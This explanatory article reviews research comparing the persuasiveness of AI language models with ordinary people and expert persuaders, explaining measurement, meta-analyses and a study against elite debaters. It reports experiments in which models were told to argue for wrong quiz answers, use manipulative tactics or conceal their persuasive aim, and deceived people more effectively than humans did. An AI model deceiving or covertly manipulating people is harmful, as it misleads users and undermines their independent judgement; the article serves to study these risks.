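# How persuasive AI systems are compared with people, and what this means for oversight

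## What it means to say an AI system is more persuasive than a person

AI persuasion occurs when an artificial intelligence system changes people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by communicating with them, usually in writing. Researchers study it mostly through experiments in which paid participants read a message or chat with a program, and report their opinions before and after. Some of these experiments also test human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and champion debaters, and found that the AI systems were more persuasive. The meaning of such a result depends on how the researchers define and measure persuasion, and whom they choose for the comparison.

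The AI systems discussed here are large language models, which are programs that have learned patterns from enormous quantities of text and use them to produce new text. Developers train them in two stages. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and acquires a broad base of information. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the second stage, post-training, as refining this base model for a purpose, for instance by training it further on selected examples or by rewarding the outputs that developers want. A prompt is the text that somebody gives the finished model. Prompts include users' questions and the standing instructions that a company or a campaign can place ahead of the conversation, which users normally never see.

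How persuasive a language model is depends on its post-training and its prompt. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports tests of eight prompting strategies and three post-training methods across 707 political issues. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, telling a model to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while telling it to present many facts and much evidence moved them by almost 11. A finding that an AI system was more persuasive than a person is therefore about a particular model with particular post-training and instructions.

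### Persuasion and its neighbours

To persuade someone is to change what they believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. The human or AI attempting this is the persuader, and the person they are trying to persuade is the persuadee.

Informing people overlaps with persuading them but has a different aim. A librarian who explains both sides of a tax proposal may change a reader's mind, but has done the job whichever side the reader takes. Mobilising people means getting them to act on a view they already hold. A campaign that texts its supporters on polling day may change the result without changing anyone's opinion, and an opinion scale would barely register the effort because the supporters were already near the top of it. An average shift in opinion also doesn't show how many people moved. A 12-point average could mean that everyone moved by 12, or that a quarter of the group moved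 by 48 and the rest didn't move. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also counted how many initial opponents became supporters.

Manipulation is harder to separate from persuasion. It works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, whereas rational persuasion gives them reasons they can inspect and reject. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, count both as persuasion. The Oxford researcher Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word only for influence through reasons, which excludes manipulation. The broader definition fits the experiments better, because a change in someone's rating doesn't show which kind of influence caused it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind told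 a model in one condition to use manipulative tactics, but still called their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest and manipulative tactics could both have contributed to the change.

Philosophers don't agree on how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and describes cases that each has trouble explaining. A teenager nagging for a phone tricks nobody, yet most people would call the nagging manipulative. Real conversations also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames the client about their body in the same session.

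The most important case for AI systems is one in which every fact presented is true but all of them support one side. As in rational persuasion, the persuadee receives relevant facts and can check each one, but choosing which facts to present is also a way of steering them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that accurate information might manipulate through selection alone. It also says that exaggerating one side probably works best on someone who believes they are getting objective advice. A barrister's closing speech is one-sided too, but nobody in court mistakes it for a neutral summary. Whether one-sided selection counts as rational persuasion or manipulation therefore seems to depend on whether the persuadee knows they are hearing an advocate. Akbulut and colleagues include this condition in their definition of rational persuasion, which requires transparent goals.

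In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that was instructed to argue from facts and evidence and to conceal its persuasive goal. Support for the policy it promoted rose by 12.6 points among people who received no disclosure, and by 6.3 points among people who first read a card quoting the chatbot's actual instructions. About half of the effect therefore remained when people knew the instructions, and that half is plausibly persuasion by reasons. The other half may have depended on people mistaking an advocate for an adviser. But the card also revealed that the chatbot had been told to conceal its goal, which could make people distrust even a good argument, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations. It is reasonable to draw the line at concealment, so that presenting one-sided facts counts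 as persuasion when the source declares its aim but begins to become manipulation when the source poses as neutral. Openly declared persuasion can still do harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the hypothetical example of someone persuaded, for good reasons, to give a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to.

### How an experiment measures the effect

The persuasive effect is the average change among persuadees minus the average change in a control group that nobody tried to persuade:

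*effect = (after − before, persuaded group) − (after − before, control group)*

Hackenburg and colleagues used a typical design to study opinions. Each persuadee first answered three questions about their agreement with a policy stance, averaged into a score from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to talk with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations ran for a median of six exchanges and 14 minutes. Afterwards, each persuadee rated the stance again.

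Random assignment makes the groups alike on average. If people picked their own partners, those who chose a chatbot might already be easier to persuade. The control conversation accounts for change that would have happened anyway, since people asked the same question twice sometimes reconsider or slip with the slider. It helps less with people who give the answer they think the researchers want, because a neutral chat doesn't hint at one. In response, Hackenburg and colleagues point to a follow-up survey months later in which part of the AI's effect remained, which should not have happened if people were only being polite.

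In a preregistered study, researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so they cannot search the results for a flattering comparison. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 of these intervals would contain the true value. If the interval for the difference between two persuaders includes zero, the study has not shown that either is better. Showing that they are equally persuasive also requires an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference large enough to matter.

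An invented example shows the arithmetic. Three groups start with average support of 40 for some policy.

| Group | Before | After | Change | Change minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with an AI | 40 | 52 | 12 | 9 |
| Talked with a human | 40 | 49 | 9 | 6 |
| Control conversation | 40 | 43 | 3 | – |

The AI's persuasive effect is 9 percentage points (pp) and the person's is 6 pp, where one percentage point is one point on the 0 to 100 scale. The AI's advantage is therefore 3 pp. The AI can also correctly be described as 1.5 times as persuasive, or 50% more persuasive, but most people would picture a larger difference from that description. The ratio alone doesn't show how large the effects are, because effects of 0.9 and 0.6 pp, or 30 and 20 pp, would produce the same ratio.

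Ratios are also sensitive to the choice of control. The raw changes of 12 and 9 have a ratio of 1.33. Subtracting the control group's change of 3 from each leaves the gap at 3 pp but raises the ratio to 1.5. If the control group had instead read one-sided information cards, as the control group of Akbulut and colleagues did, and the cards alone had raised support by 6 points to 46, the effects would be 6 and 3. The AI would then be "twice as persuasive", even though the conversations were the same. What a study calls a "control" therefore needs checking. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the control group talked with the persuasive chatbot but saw no disclosure, so the 12.6 points are a raw change with no drift subtracted.

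Differences in points and ratios can give very different impressions of the same results. Science News reported the step from 8.3 to almost 11 points as "27 percent more persuasive". The contrast is sharpest in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, which they did not preregister. Among the people who came back, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp. The gap shrank from 5.6 pp to 1.5 pp, but the ratio rose from about 1.8 to nearly 5, so the AI's lead had grown if measured as a ratio. The later ratio has no stable value, because the interval for the human effect runs from −1.1 to 1.9. It is safer to report differences in points, along with the size of each effect.

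### The choices behind a comparison

Studies compare AI systems with very different kinds of people. Hackenburg and colleagues used five groups: online workers picked at random and paid £12 an hour, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, canvassers paid £140 an hour, elite debaters, and many of the same debaters after coaching. Many other studies have no human persuaders. Of seven representative experiments that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, four lack a human baseline, and one of the other three used real covert propaganda as its baseline. Without a human comparison, a large effect shows that a system persuades, but not whether a person would have done better.

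The comparison also depends on the medium. Simon reports that in the large British study of political persuasion, conversation with an AI was between 41% and 52% more effective than a single static message, depending on the model. The same AI and person can therefore compare differently in written messages than in live conversation. Text chat also suits some persuaders better than others. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed people who would otherwise have pasted in prepared answers. The persuaders in their study were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, whereas much persuasion happens between people who know each other.

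Whether an AI system is more persuasive than a person also depends on the outcome measured. The experiments in the table by Bengio and colleagues measure outcomes as different as agreement with a policy, belief in an answer to a trivia question and the rate of errors in a task. A persuader who shifts opinions may not get people to act. It also matters when the outcome is measured, since the follow-up figures show that a 13-point effect on the day can shrink to 2 points a few months later.

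### The words and their supposed author

The remaining choice is what people are told about who is trying to persuade them. An AI system might be more persuasive because it writes better arguments, or because people respond differently to a machine. Researchers separate these explanations by keeping the message the same and changing who it is attributed to. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written policy message and attributed it to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The difference in this shift between the AI label and the human label was −1.04 points, with an interval from −2.89 to 0.80, so a modest penalty for the AI label remains possible.

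Earlier work had suggested a clearer penalty. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) lists several studies in which people preferred arguments attributed to a human or judged them more persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues point out, though, that judging an argument persuasive is different from being moved by it. By contrast, in research described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to hearing an opposing policy position when they believed it came from an AI.

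For conversations, the evidence conflicts on whether an AI persuades people less when they know it is an AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, introduced the same chatbot to some participants as an AI and to others as an expert, and found no significant difference in how far it reduced their unfounded beliefs. The disguise was imperfect, since only 45% of the "expert" group clearly referred to a human in their closing comments, and 21% suspected an AI. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, ran a similar test on beliefs about COVID-19 and excluded participants who doubted they were talking with a human. Relative to a control group, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.9 points when people believed they were talking with an AI and by 13.8 when they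 believed it was a person. Ballot and colleagues suspect that people care more about who is speaking when the subject is health, and that attitudes to chatbots have become more negative since the earlier study. Either would explain the conflict, but no study has tested them directly.

In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 98 to 99% of participants in every group, labelled or not, already knew they were talking with an AI. A prominent AI label therefore gave them no new information, and the chatbot's effect was practically the same with the label as without it (13.1 points against 12.6). This result is relevant to labelling rules, but it is hardly evidence of what would happen if people took the chatbot for a person.

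Whether people know they are dealing with an AI affects how to interpret any comparison of human and AI persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell the people being persuaded which kind of partner they had, so their comparison mostly concerns the words and how they were delivered, though replies of nearly 300 words arriving in under a second must have given some people a strong hint. An advantage measured this way could shrink where people know they are dealing with an AI and object to it. The 5.9-point gap between labels in the COVID-19 study is almost twice the AI's advantage in the invented example.

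Some disagreements about AI persuasion are about what "persuasion" means. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) uses "persuasion, broadly construed" to include building relationships, capturing attention, reshaping identities, mass persuasion and outright deception. Linch places current AI systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional by that standard, but accepts that they beat professionals in the laboratory. These judgments are compatible because a 14-minute text chat with a stranger who has agreed to take part tests one skill from that list. Someone who could succeed in every such chat might still be unable to get a busy voter to reply to a first message.

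## AI systems compared with ordinary people

For years, most comparisons found AI systems about as persuasive as people. Clear leads for AI systems appear mainly in studies published since 2025, most of which used live conversation. An AI system has an advantage when the confidence interval for its lead lies above zero, and parity when that interval is close enough to zero to rule out a difference that matters. Many results that researchers describe as "on par" meet neither standard, because the interval is so wide that either side could be well ahead.

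### Early systems and written messages

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) was the first large summary of the research. This meta-analysis, which averages results across many studies, pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found AI and human communicators equally persuasive overall. AI was weaker at changing behavioural intentions, meaning what people say they plan to do. It had more influence than people on actual behaviour when communication ran one way, but not when users could reply. A research summary from CityU, Huang's university in Hong Kong, attributes this to people crediting machines with accuracy and objectivity. The summary's examples of AI include smart speakers, robot journalists, recommendation systems and AI doctors as well as chatbots. The meta-analysis appeared in August 2023, so most of its experiments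 must predate capable language models. It is better evidence of how people respond to machines as sources than of how well current models argue.

Early systems did worse against skilled opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues note that those facing professional debaters could not match their rhetorical performance.

In 2024 the AI company Anthropic tested how persuasive single written arguments were by asking people how far they supported a claim, showing them an argument by a person or a language model, and asking again. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that each generation of models was more persuasive than the last. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, approve of the before-and-after measurement but find the design unclear. Repeat participants were much more common among readers of the human arguments,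 and the analysis compared arguments about different claims. Either could have distorted the measured gap in persuasiveness between AI and human writers.

*GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were also no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, although they did better in three of 12 cases. In spoken conversation, the model had 65% of the persuasive effect of a human speaker.

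*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed test of written messages that also compared AI with professionals. The study recruited 4,955 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Eight political consultants wrote messages of under 200 words for and against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote messages of similar length. Some were plain, while others used "partisan role-play", in which the prompt told GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of a Democrat or a Republican without naming the party. A control group rated their support for the statements without reading anything. Participants in the other groups read one message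 per issue before giving their ratings.

Role-play made little difference to how persuasive GPT-4's messages were, although the researchers had expected people to listen more readily to someone who seemed to share their outlook. Messages in the voice of the reader's own party were more persuasive than messages in the other party's voice by 1.7 points when they argued for a statement and 0.6 points when they argued against it, but neither difference was significant. Role-play matched to the reader's party was also not significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without role-play. The imitation may have been poor, since readers correctly identified the intended party only 46% of the time.

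GPT-4 did better against the consultants. Its matched role-play messages led by 4.2 points when arguing for the statements, but by a non-significant 1.1 points when arguing against them. Plain GPT-4 led by 3.0 points when arguing for the statements and 2.4 points when arguing against them. Both of these leads were significant, but the researchers had not preregistered the comparison.

These averages combine different results for right-leaning and left-leaning messages. On right-leaning messages, role-playing GPT-4 beat the consultants by 6.7 points on rigged elections, 5.9 on vaccine mandates and 4.9 on deportations, but it had no significant lead on any issue with left-leaning ones. All eight consultants were Democrats. Their right-leaning messages were about as long as their others, so they don't seem to have put in less effort, but they may have been worse at arguing for positions they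 reject. The left-leaning messages are therefore the fairer test, and on those GPT-4 roughly matched the consultants. However, that comparison used only three consultant-written messages per position, and the consultants normally work in teams and may take weeks over such material.

### Debates with and without personal data

Live conversation lets a persuader answer the other person's objections. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran 600 debates with 900 Americans on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant, and software assigned the sides at random, regardless of participants' own views. Participants had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, and they rated their agreement with the proposition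 from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half of the conditions, the opponent also saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

Salvi and colleagues measured the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent's side after a debate. They compared each condition with debates between two people who had no personal data about each other.

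| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

An 81% rise in the odds means a smaller rise in the share of people who agree. Suppose 40% of people who debated an ordinary human opponent ended at 4 or above on agreement with that opponent. Their odds would be 40 to 60, and raising them by 81% would bring the share to about 55%. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal data gained 0.36 points over the human baseline on the five-point scale.

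GPT-4 was more persuasive than people when it had personal data. Salvi and colleagues describe GPT-4 without the data as on par with people, but the confidence interval ranges from modestly less persuasive to much more persuasive, so the experiment did not show that the two were equally persuasive.

The original paper also reported that GPT-4 with personal data was significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew this claim because of a calculation error. The corrected difference is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% and a p-value of .07, above the usual .05 cutoff for significance. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than people, but it does not show that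 the data were the reason.

In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, debate participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. Expressing a view can strengthen a person's belief in it, so the persuaders were working against the effect of the participants' own arguments. In an ordinary chat, where only one party is trying to persuade, the gap between AI and human persuaders could be larger or smaller.

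### Steering people to right and wrong answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 Americans a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. (An earlier version listed Philipp Schoenegger as first author.) Because quiz answers can be marked right or wrong, unlike opinions about school uniforms, the researchers could separate truthful persuasion from deception. Some questions were trivia, some paired the right answer with an invented one, and some asked for forecasts, such as whether it would rain in Phoenix on a given day.

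Of these quiz takers, 180 worked alone. The rest discussed each question in a text chat, half with a human persuader and half with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For every question, the software told the persuader whether to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not help them. The 50 most persuasive of the 354 human persuaders earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee, and accurate quiz takers could earn the same bonus.

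A follow-up study paired 374 new quiz takers with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. It had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the people from the first study, using only the question types found in both quizzes. This comparison is weaker because participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies. The table shows compliance, the share of questions on which quiz takers chose the answer the persuader was pushing.

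| AI system and direction | With the AI | With people | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, towards the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | +3.5 (p = .010) |
| Claude, towards the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | +10.3 (p < .001) |
| DeepSeek, towards the right answer | 91.9% | 89.8% | +2.1 (p = .161) |
| DeepSeek, towards the wrong answer | 34.7% | 28.2% | +6.5 (p = .013) |

Both models beat people at deception, but only Claude beat them at truthful persuasion, and only slightly. People working alone already got about 70% of the answers right, which left truthful persuaders little room for improvement, so these results don't show that AI systems are naturally better at lying than at truthful persuasion. When Liu and colleagues removed the 12 easiest questions, Claude's lead in truthful persuasion was no longer significant, while its lead in deception remained.

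Compliance includes answers that people would have given anyway, so accuracy relative to the solo group is a better measure of harm and benefit. Truthful advice from Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points, and truthful advice from people raised it by 7.8. Deceptive advice from Claude lowered it by 15.1 points, almost twice the 7.8-point drop caused by deceptive advice from people. In the follow-up study, truthful advice from DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points and deceptive advice lowered it by 17.5, relative to that study's own solo group.

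Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of people, but its lead shrank by roughly one point per question, mainly because quiz takers grew more resistant to its wrong answers. After they had stayed highly confident in a right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their later compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. Experiments with a single short conversation may therefore overstate an AI system's lead in settings where people can catch and remember its mistakes.

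### Why the average shows no difference

These results seem to conflict with the most recent meta-analysis. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, searched for studies up to May 2025 that directly compared language models with people. Only seven met their criteria, with 12 estimates and 17,422 participants between them. The studies used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g:

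*g = (average with AI − average with people) ÷ standard deviation*

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary around the average. The full formula also includes a small correction for small samples. A positive g means the AI was more persuasive than people. In the quiz experiment, overall compliance was 7.6 points higher with Claude than with people, and the standard deviation was about 20, so g is roughly 0.38.

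The pooled result was g = 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093 and p = .530. On a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be a lead of half a point, with an interval from about −1 to +2 points. This is narrow enough to call AI systems and people equally persuasive on average. But the individual estimates varied a lot, and chance doesn't account for about 76% of that variation. An average near zero can include sizable differences in both directions. For example, nine studies that each found −0.06 and three that each found +0.25 would also have a simple average of about 0.02.

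Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the conversation design and the subject area explained this variation. None was significant when tested alone, but together they accounted for about 82% of the variation between studies. In the combined analysis, AI's persuasiveness relative to people was 0.49 higher in live conversation than in single messages, 0.22 higher on health than on politics, and 0.24 higher for GPT-4 models than for Claude models.

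Relying on these figures would be unwise. The combined analysis fits six numbers to 12 estimates, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitting, which means matching chance patterns in the data. One of its results is that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than the newer GPT-4 models. It also implies a g of 0.44 for live conversations with GPT-4 about health, which none of the seven studies tested.

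The differences in what the human side did in each study explain more. Chen and colleagues supplied two of the 12 estimates and almost half of the participants, and both of their experiments compared the chatbot with video. The first used a three-minute video of a teacher talking about undocumented students who could not afford college, which the researchers chose because it had worked unusually well in earlier research. Support for the policies rose by 0.363 points on a five-point scale among people who chatted with Claude and by 0.349 among those who watched the video. Five weeks later the figures were 0.206 and 0.196. In the second experiment, campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds did slightly better than the chatbot, by 0.059 points. These results are good evidence that a Claude model in early 2025 roughly matched polished campaign material, but they don't compare AI with a person in conversation.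 The use of videos may also explain why Claude models looked weaker than GPT-4 in the combined analysis, since GPT-4's opponents in live conversation were other participants typing under time pressure.

Seven of the other estimates came from single written messages, most of them written by versions of GPT-3. Two of those estimates measured only how persuasive readers judged the messages to be, which Chen and colleagues say rarely matches how much messages change minds. Better models may also have less of an advantage when they send only a single message. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports a test of 24 models on 25,982 Americans, in which increasing a model's size brought smaller and smaller gains in persuasiveness.

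In the remaining three estimates, with 1,308 participants, an AI and a person both held live conversations. These estimates come from the debates of Salvi and colleagues and the first quiz of Liu and colleagues. The AI had a significant advantage in two of them, and the third was inconclusive. The average across all 12 estimates can therefore be close to zero even if AI systems have a clear lead in live conversation. The newest model in the meta-analysis was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which used models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the AI was 8.2 percentage points more persuasive than randomly chosen members of the public, with an interval from 6.7 to 9.7.

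### Whether the human opponents were too weak

Most of the people in the live comparisons were crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. They may have had no talent for persuasion and little reason to try. Participants in the debate experiment received about $3.15 each, with nothing extra for changing an opponent's mind. They also had to defend positions they might not hold, although GPT-4 with personal data was still more persuasive than the human debaters when Salvi and colleagues counted only those who argued for what they believed.

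The quiz experiment offered bonuses, but many human persuaders still made little effort. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. One began arguing that New Zealand was the country south-east of Australia by saying that it "sounds better". The persuadees also had little at stake. Giving way on a trivia question loses a quiz taker a small chance of £10, while someone who changes sides on immigration may have to explain it to their friends.

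Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much difference stronger opponents would make. Their random crowd workers, who could earn a £10 bonus by finishing in the top tenth, had a persuasive effect of 4.7 percentage points. The researchers also ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 workers held 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. The 87 who took part earned twice the random workers' hourly rate, competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and received about £8 per conversation, depending on how they performed relative to the AI.

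These selected workers had an effect of 7.2 pp, about one and a half times that of the random workers. This cut the AI's lead by about a third, from 8.2 pp to 5.6 pp, which shows that weak opponents do inflate its advantage. The experiment can't separate the effects of talent, practice and money, because the selected workers had more of all three. The random workers are still the more relevant group for a comparison with ordinary people, since most people who argue about politics online haven't won a tournament or been offered £1,000 to do it well.

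## AI systems compared with expert persuaders

The winners of the online tournament were amateurs, and a harder test for an AI system is to compete against people who persuade for a living or win prizes for it. Deciding who counts as an expert is difficult because persuaders have no equivalent of chess ratings, which are based on results. Most persuaders never find out how far they changed anyone's mind. A fundraiser, for example, cannot tell which donors would have given anyway. Experience and reputation are therefore rough guides to skill, and someone who excels at one kind of persuasion may be ordinary at another.

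### Who the experts were

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people with different claims to expertise. The tournament winners' claim rested on measured results. The researchers took the idea from forecasting, where a few people, known as superforecasters, consistently beat their peers at predicting events. Over three weeks and four rounds, entrants tried to change the opinions of 2,634 persuadees, and the entrants with the largest estimated effects advanced. Each winner had held about 13 conversations by the end, and opinion changes vary a lot between persuadees, so luck must have decided some of the places.

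All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they included four world champions and 11 continental champions. On average they had competed for almost nine years. Hackenburg and colleagues chose debaters because earlier experiments had shown that argumentative, fact-filled conversations are good at changing views on policy, and debaters train to produce facts and arguments quickly.

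Competitive debating is an unusual kind of persuasion. *Beliefs and Attitudes in Debating Competitions*, the registration of a study of university debaters, describes tournaments in which teams learn the motion only 30 minutes before they speak and organisers assign them a side at random. Debaters become good at quickly building a case for positions they may not hold. They also speak to judges, who decide which team argued better and can do so without changing their own opinions.

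The 19 professional canvassers in the attitude experiment came from a British fundraising firm, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations with the public for various causes. Unlike debaters, they are used to strangers who haven't asked to be persuaded. But asking for a charity donation is a different task from changing someone's opinion of the pension age.

Linch distinguishes typical professionals from people at what he calls the peak human level, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation. The canvassers seem to be typical professionals, while the debaters are near the peak of one specialised skill. Nobody in the experiments had shown that they were at the peak of persuasion in general.

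### How the conversations worked

The researchers built a web application that matched people live. During a four-hour window each day, human persuaders logged in and waited alongside the AI models. The software randomly assigned each persuadee as they arrived. The persuadee and their partner then took strict turns. Persuadees could leave after the second turn, and the software closed any conversation in which one side did nothing for four minutes. The researchers never asked persuadees to guess whether their partner was human, because most of them took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones.

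All the groups argued for the same ten policy stances. The debaters had picked these by discussion and vote, as the ones they expected to argue most persuasively. Persuaders had to argue that the UK should:

- allow more immigrants
- raise the state pension age
- abolish the two-child benefit cap, which limits some welfare payments to a family's first two children
- keep the monarchy
- legalise physician-assisted suicide
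- ban social media for under-16s
- return historic objects such as the Parthenon Marbles
- protect controversial speech at universities
- impose tougher penalties on peaceful protesters who block roads, railways or energy sites
- back a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up some territory

The wording of each stance included a drawback, so persuadees saw an objection before the conversation began. For example, the stance on immigration was that the UK should allow more immigrants even if this strained public services.

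Across the experiments, the AI persuaders were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6. The researchers prompted them to focus on providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research on political persuasion. This gave the AI a small advantage, because the strategy had already been tested on thousands of people, while the human persuaders had to rely on their own judgement.

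The human experts had a financial incentive to be persuasive. In each expert group, the four most persuasive people won £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Tournament winners and debaters could also earn a bonus for each conversation, in proportion to their persuasive effect, with £15 for matching the AI's effect. The average bonus was about £8.50 a conversation.

### The AI's lead over each group

The table shows each group's persuasive effect relative to the control conversation, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

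| Human group | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random lay people | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |

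Every interval lies well above zero, so by the standard used for the earlier comparisons, the AI had an advantage over all four groups. The AI's effect was about 13 percentage points. Its lead over elite debaters was a little more than half its lead over random crowd workers.

The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, despite their thousands of conversations. Their estimated effect was 0.3 pp lower, far too small a difference to rank the two groups. The canvassers' experience may have helped little because much of what they learn on doorsteps, such as how to read a face or keep someone from walking away, has no use in a text chat. They also had less preparation than the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues sent them the issues a week ahead but gave them no paid research time or practice conversations on the platform. The debaters' result is therefore better evidence of what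 well-prepared experts can do in this setting, even though the canvassers' hourly pay was almost five times as high.

The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders on each of the ten issues, not just on average, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues also divided the people being persuaded into 49 overlapping subgroups by demographic, political and psychological characteristics. The AI was significantly more persuasive in 46 of them.

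The lead was larger among people who initially agreed less with the stance. It was 8.7 pp at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, where people were fairly opposed, and 3.7 pp at the 75th. People who already agree have less room to move up the scale, so one persuader has less room to outdo another. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 pp at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 pp at the 75th).

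Dropouts could have biased these three studies. Between 4 and 5% of the persuadees found a partner but never gave a final rating, and in the first two studies this was more common among those with a human partner. If human persuaders had been about to win over the people who left, the results would overstate the AI systems' lead. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the lead under the least favourable assumptions about who had left, a method called Lee bounds, and it remained above zero.

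### Coaching debaters with the AI that beat them

In board games, people have improved after exposure to AI systems that play better than any human. If persuaders could learn from AI in the same way, AI's lead over them might be temporary. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by inviting the elite debaters back, and 43 of the 56 returned.

The debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its prompt. They could also reread their own conversations, see how far each one had moved the persuadee, and stop at any point to see what the AI would have written in their place. Until then, none of the persuaders had received feedback on how persuasive they were. The debaters had learned nothing about their effect during their earlier practice, and the tournament's entrants had learned only whether they had advanced to the next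 round.

The debaters then argued the same issues again, for the same prizes. This time their messages were 19% longer, and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, an increase of only 1.6 from about three. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 pp (interval −0.5 to 2.5), which was not statistically significant. The AI was still 4.1 pp ahead (interval 2.5 to 5.7).

Before coaching, the AI's lead over the debaters within their own study was 6.0 pp. (The 4.6 in the table is smaller because it compares the debaters with the AI's average over all three studies.) The gap therefore narrowed by 1.9 pp, about twice as much as the debaters improved. The rest of the narrowing presumably reflects a slightly lower estimate for the AI in the second study rather than an effect of coaching.

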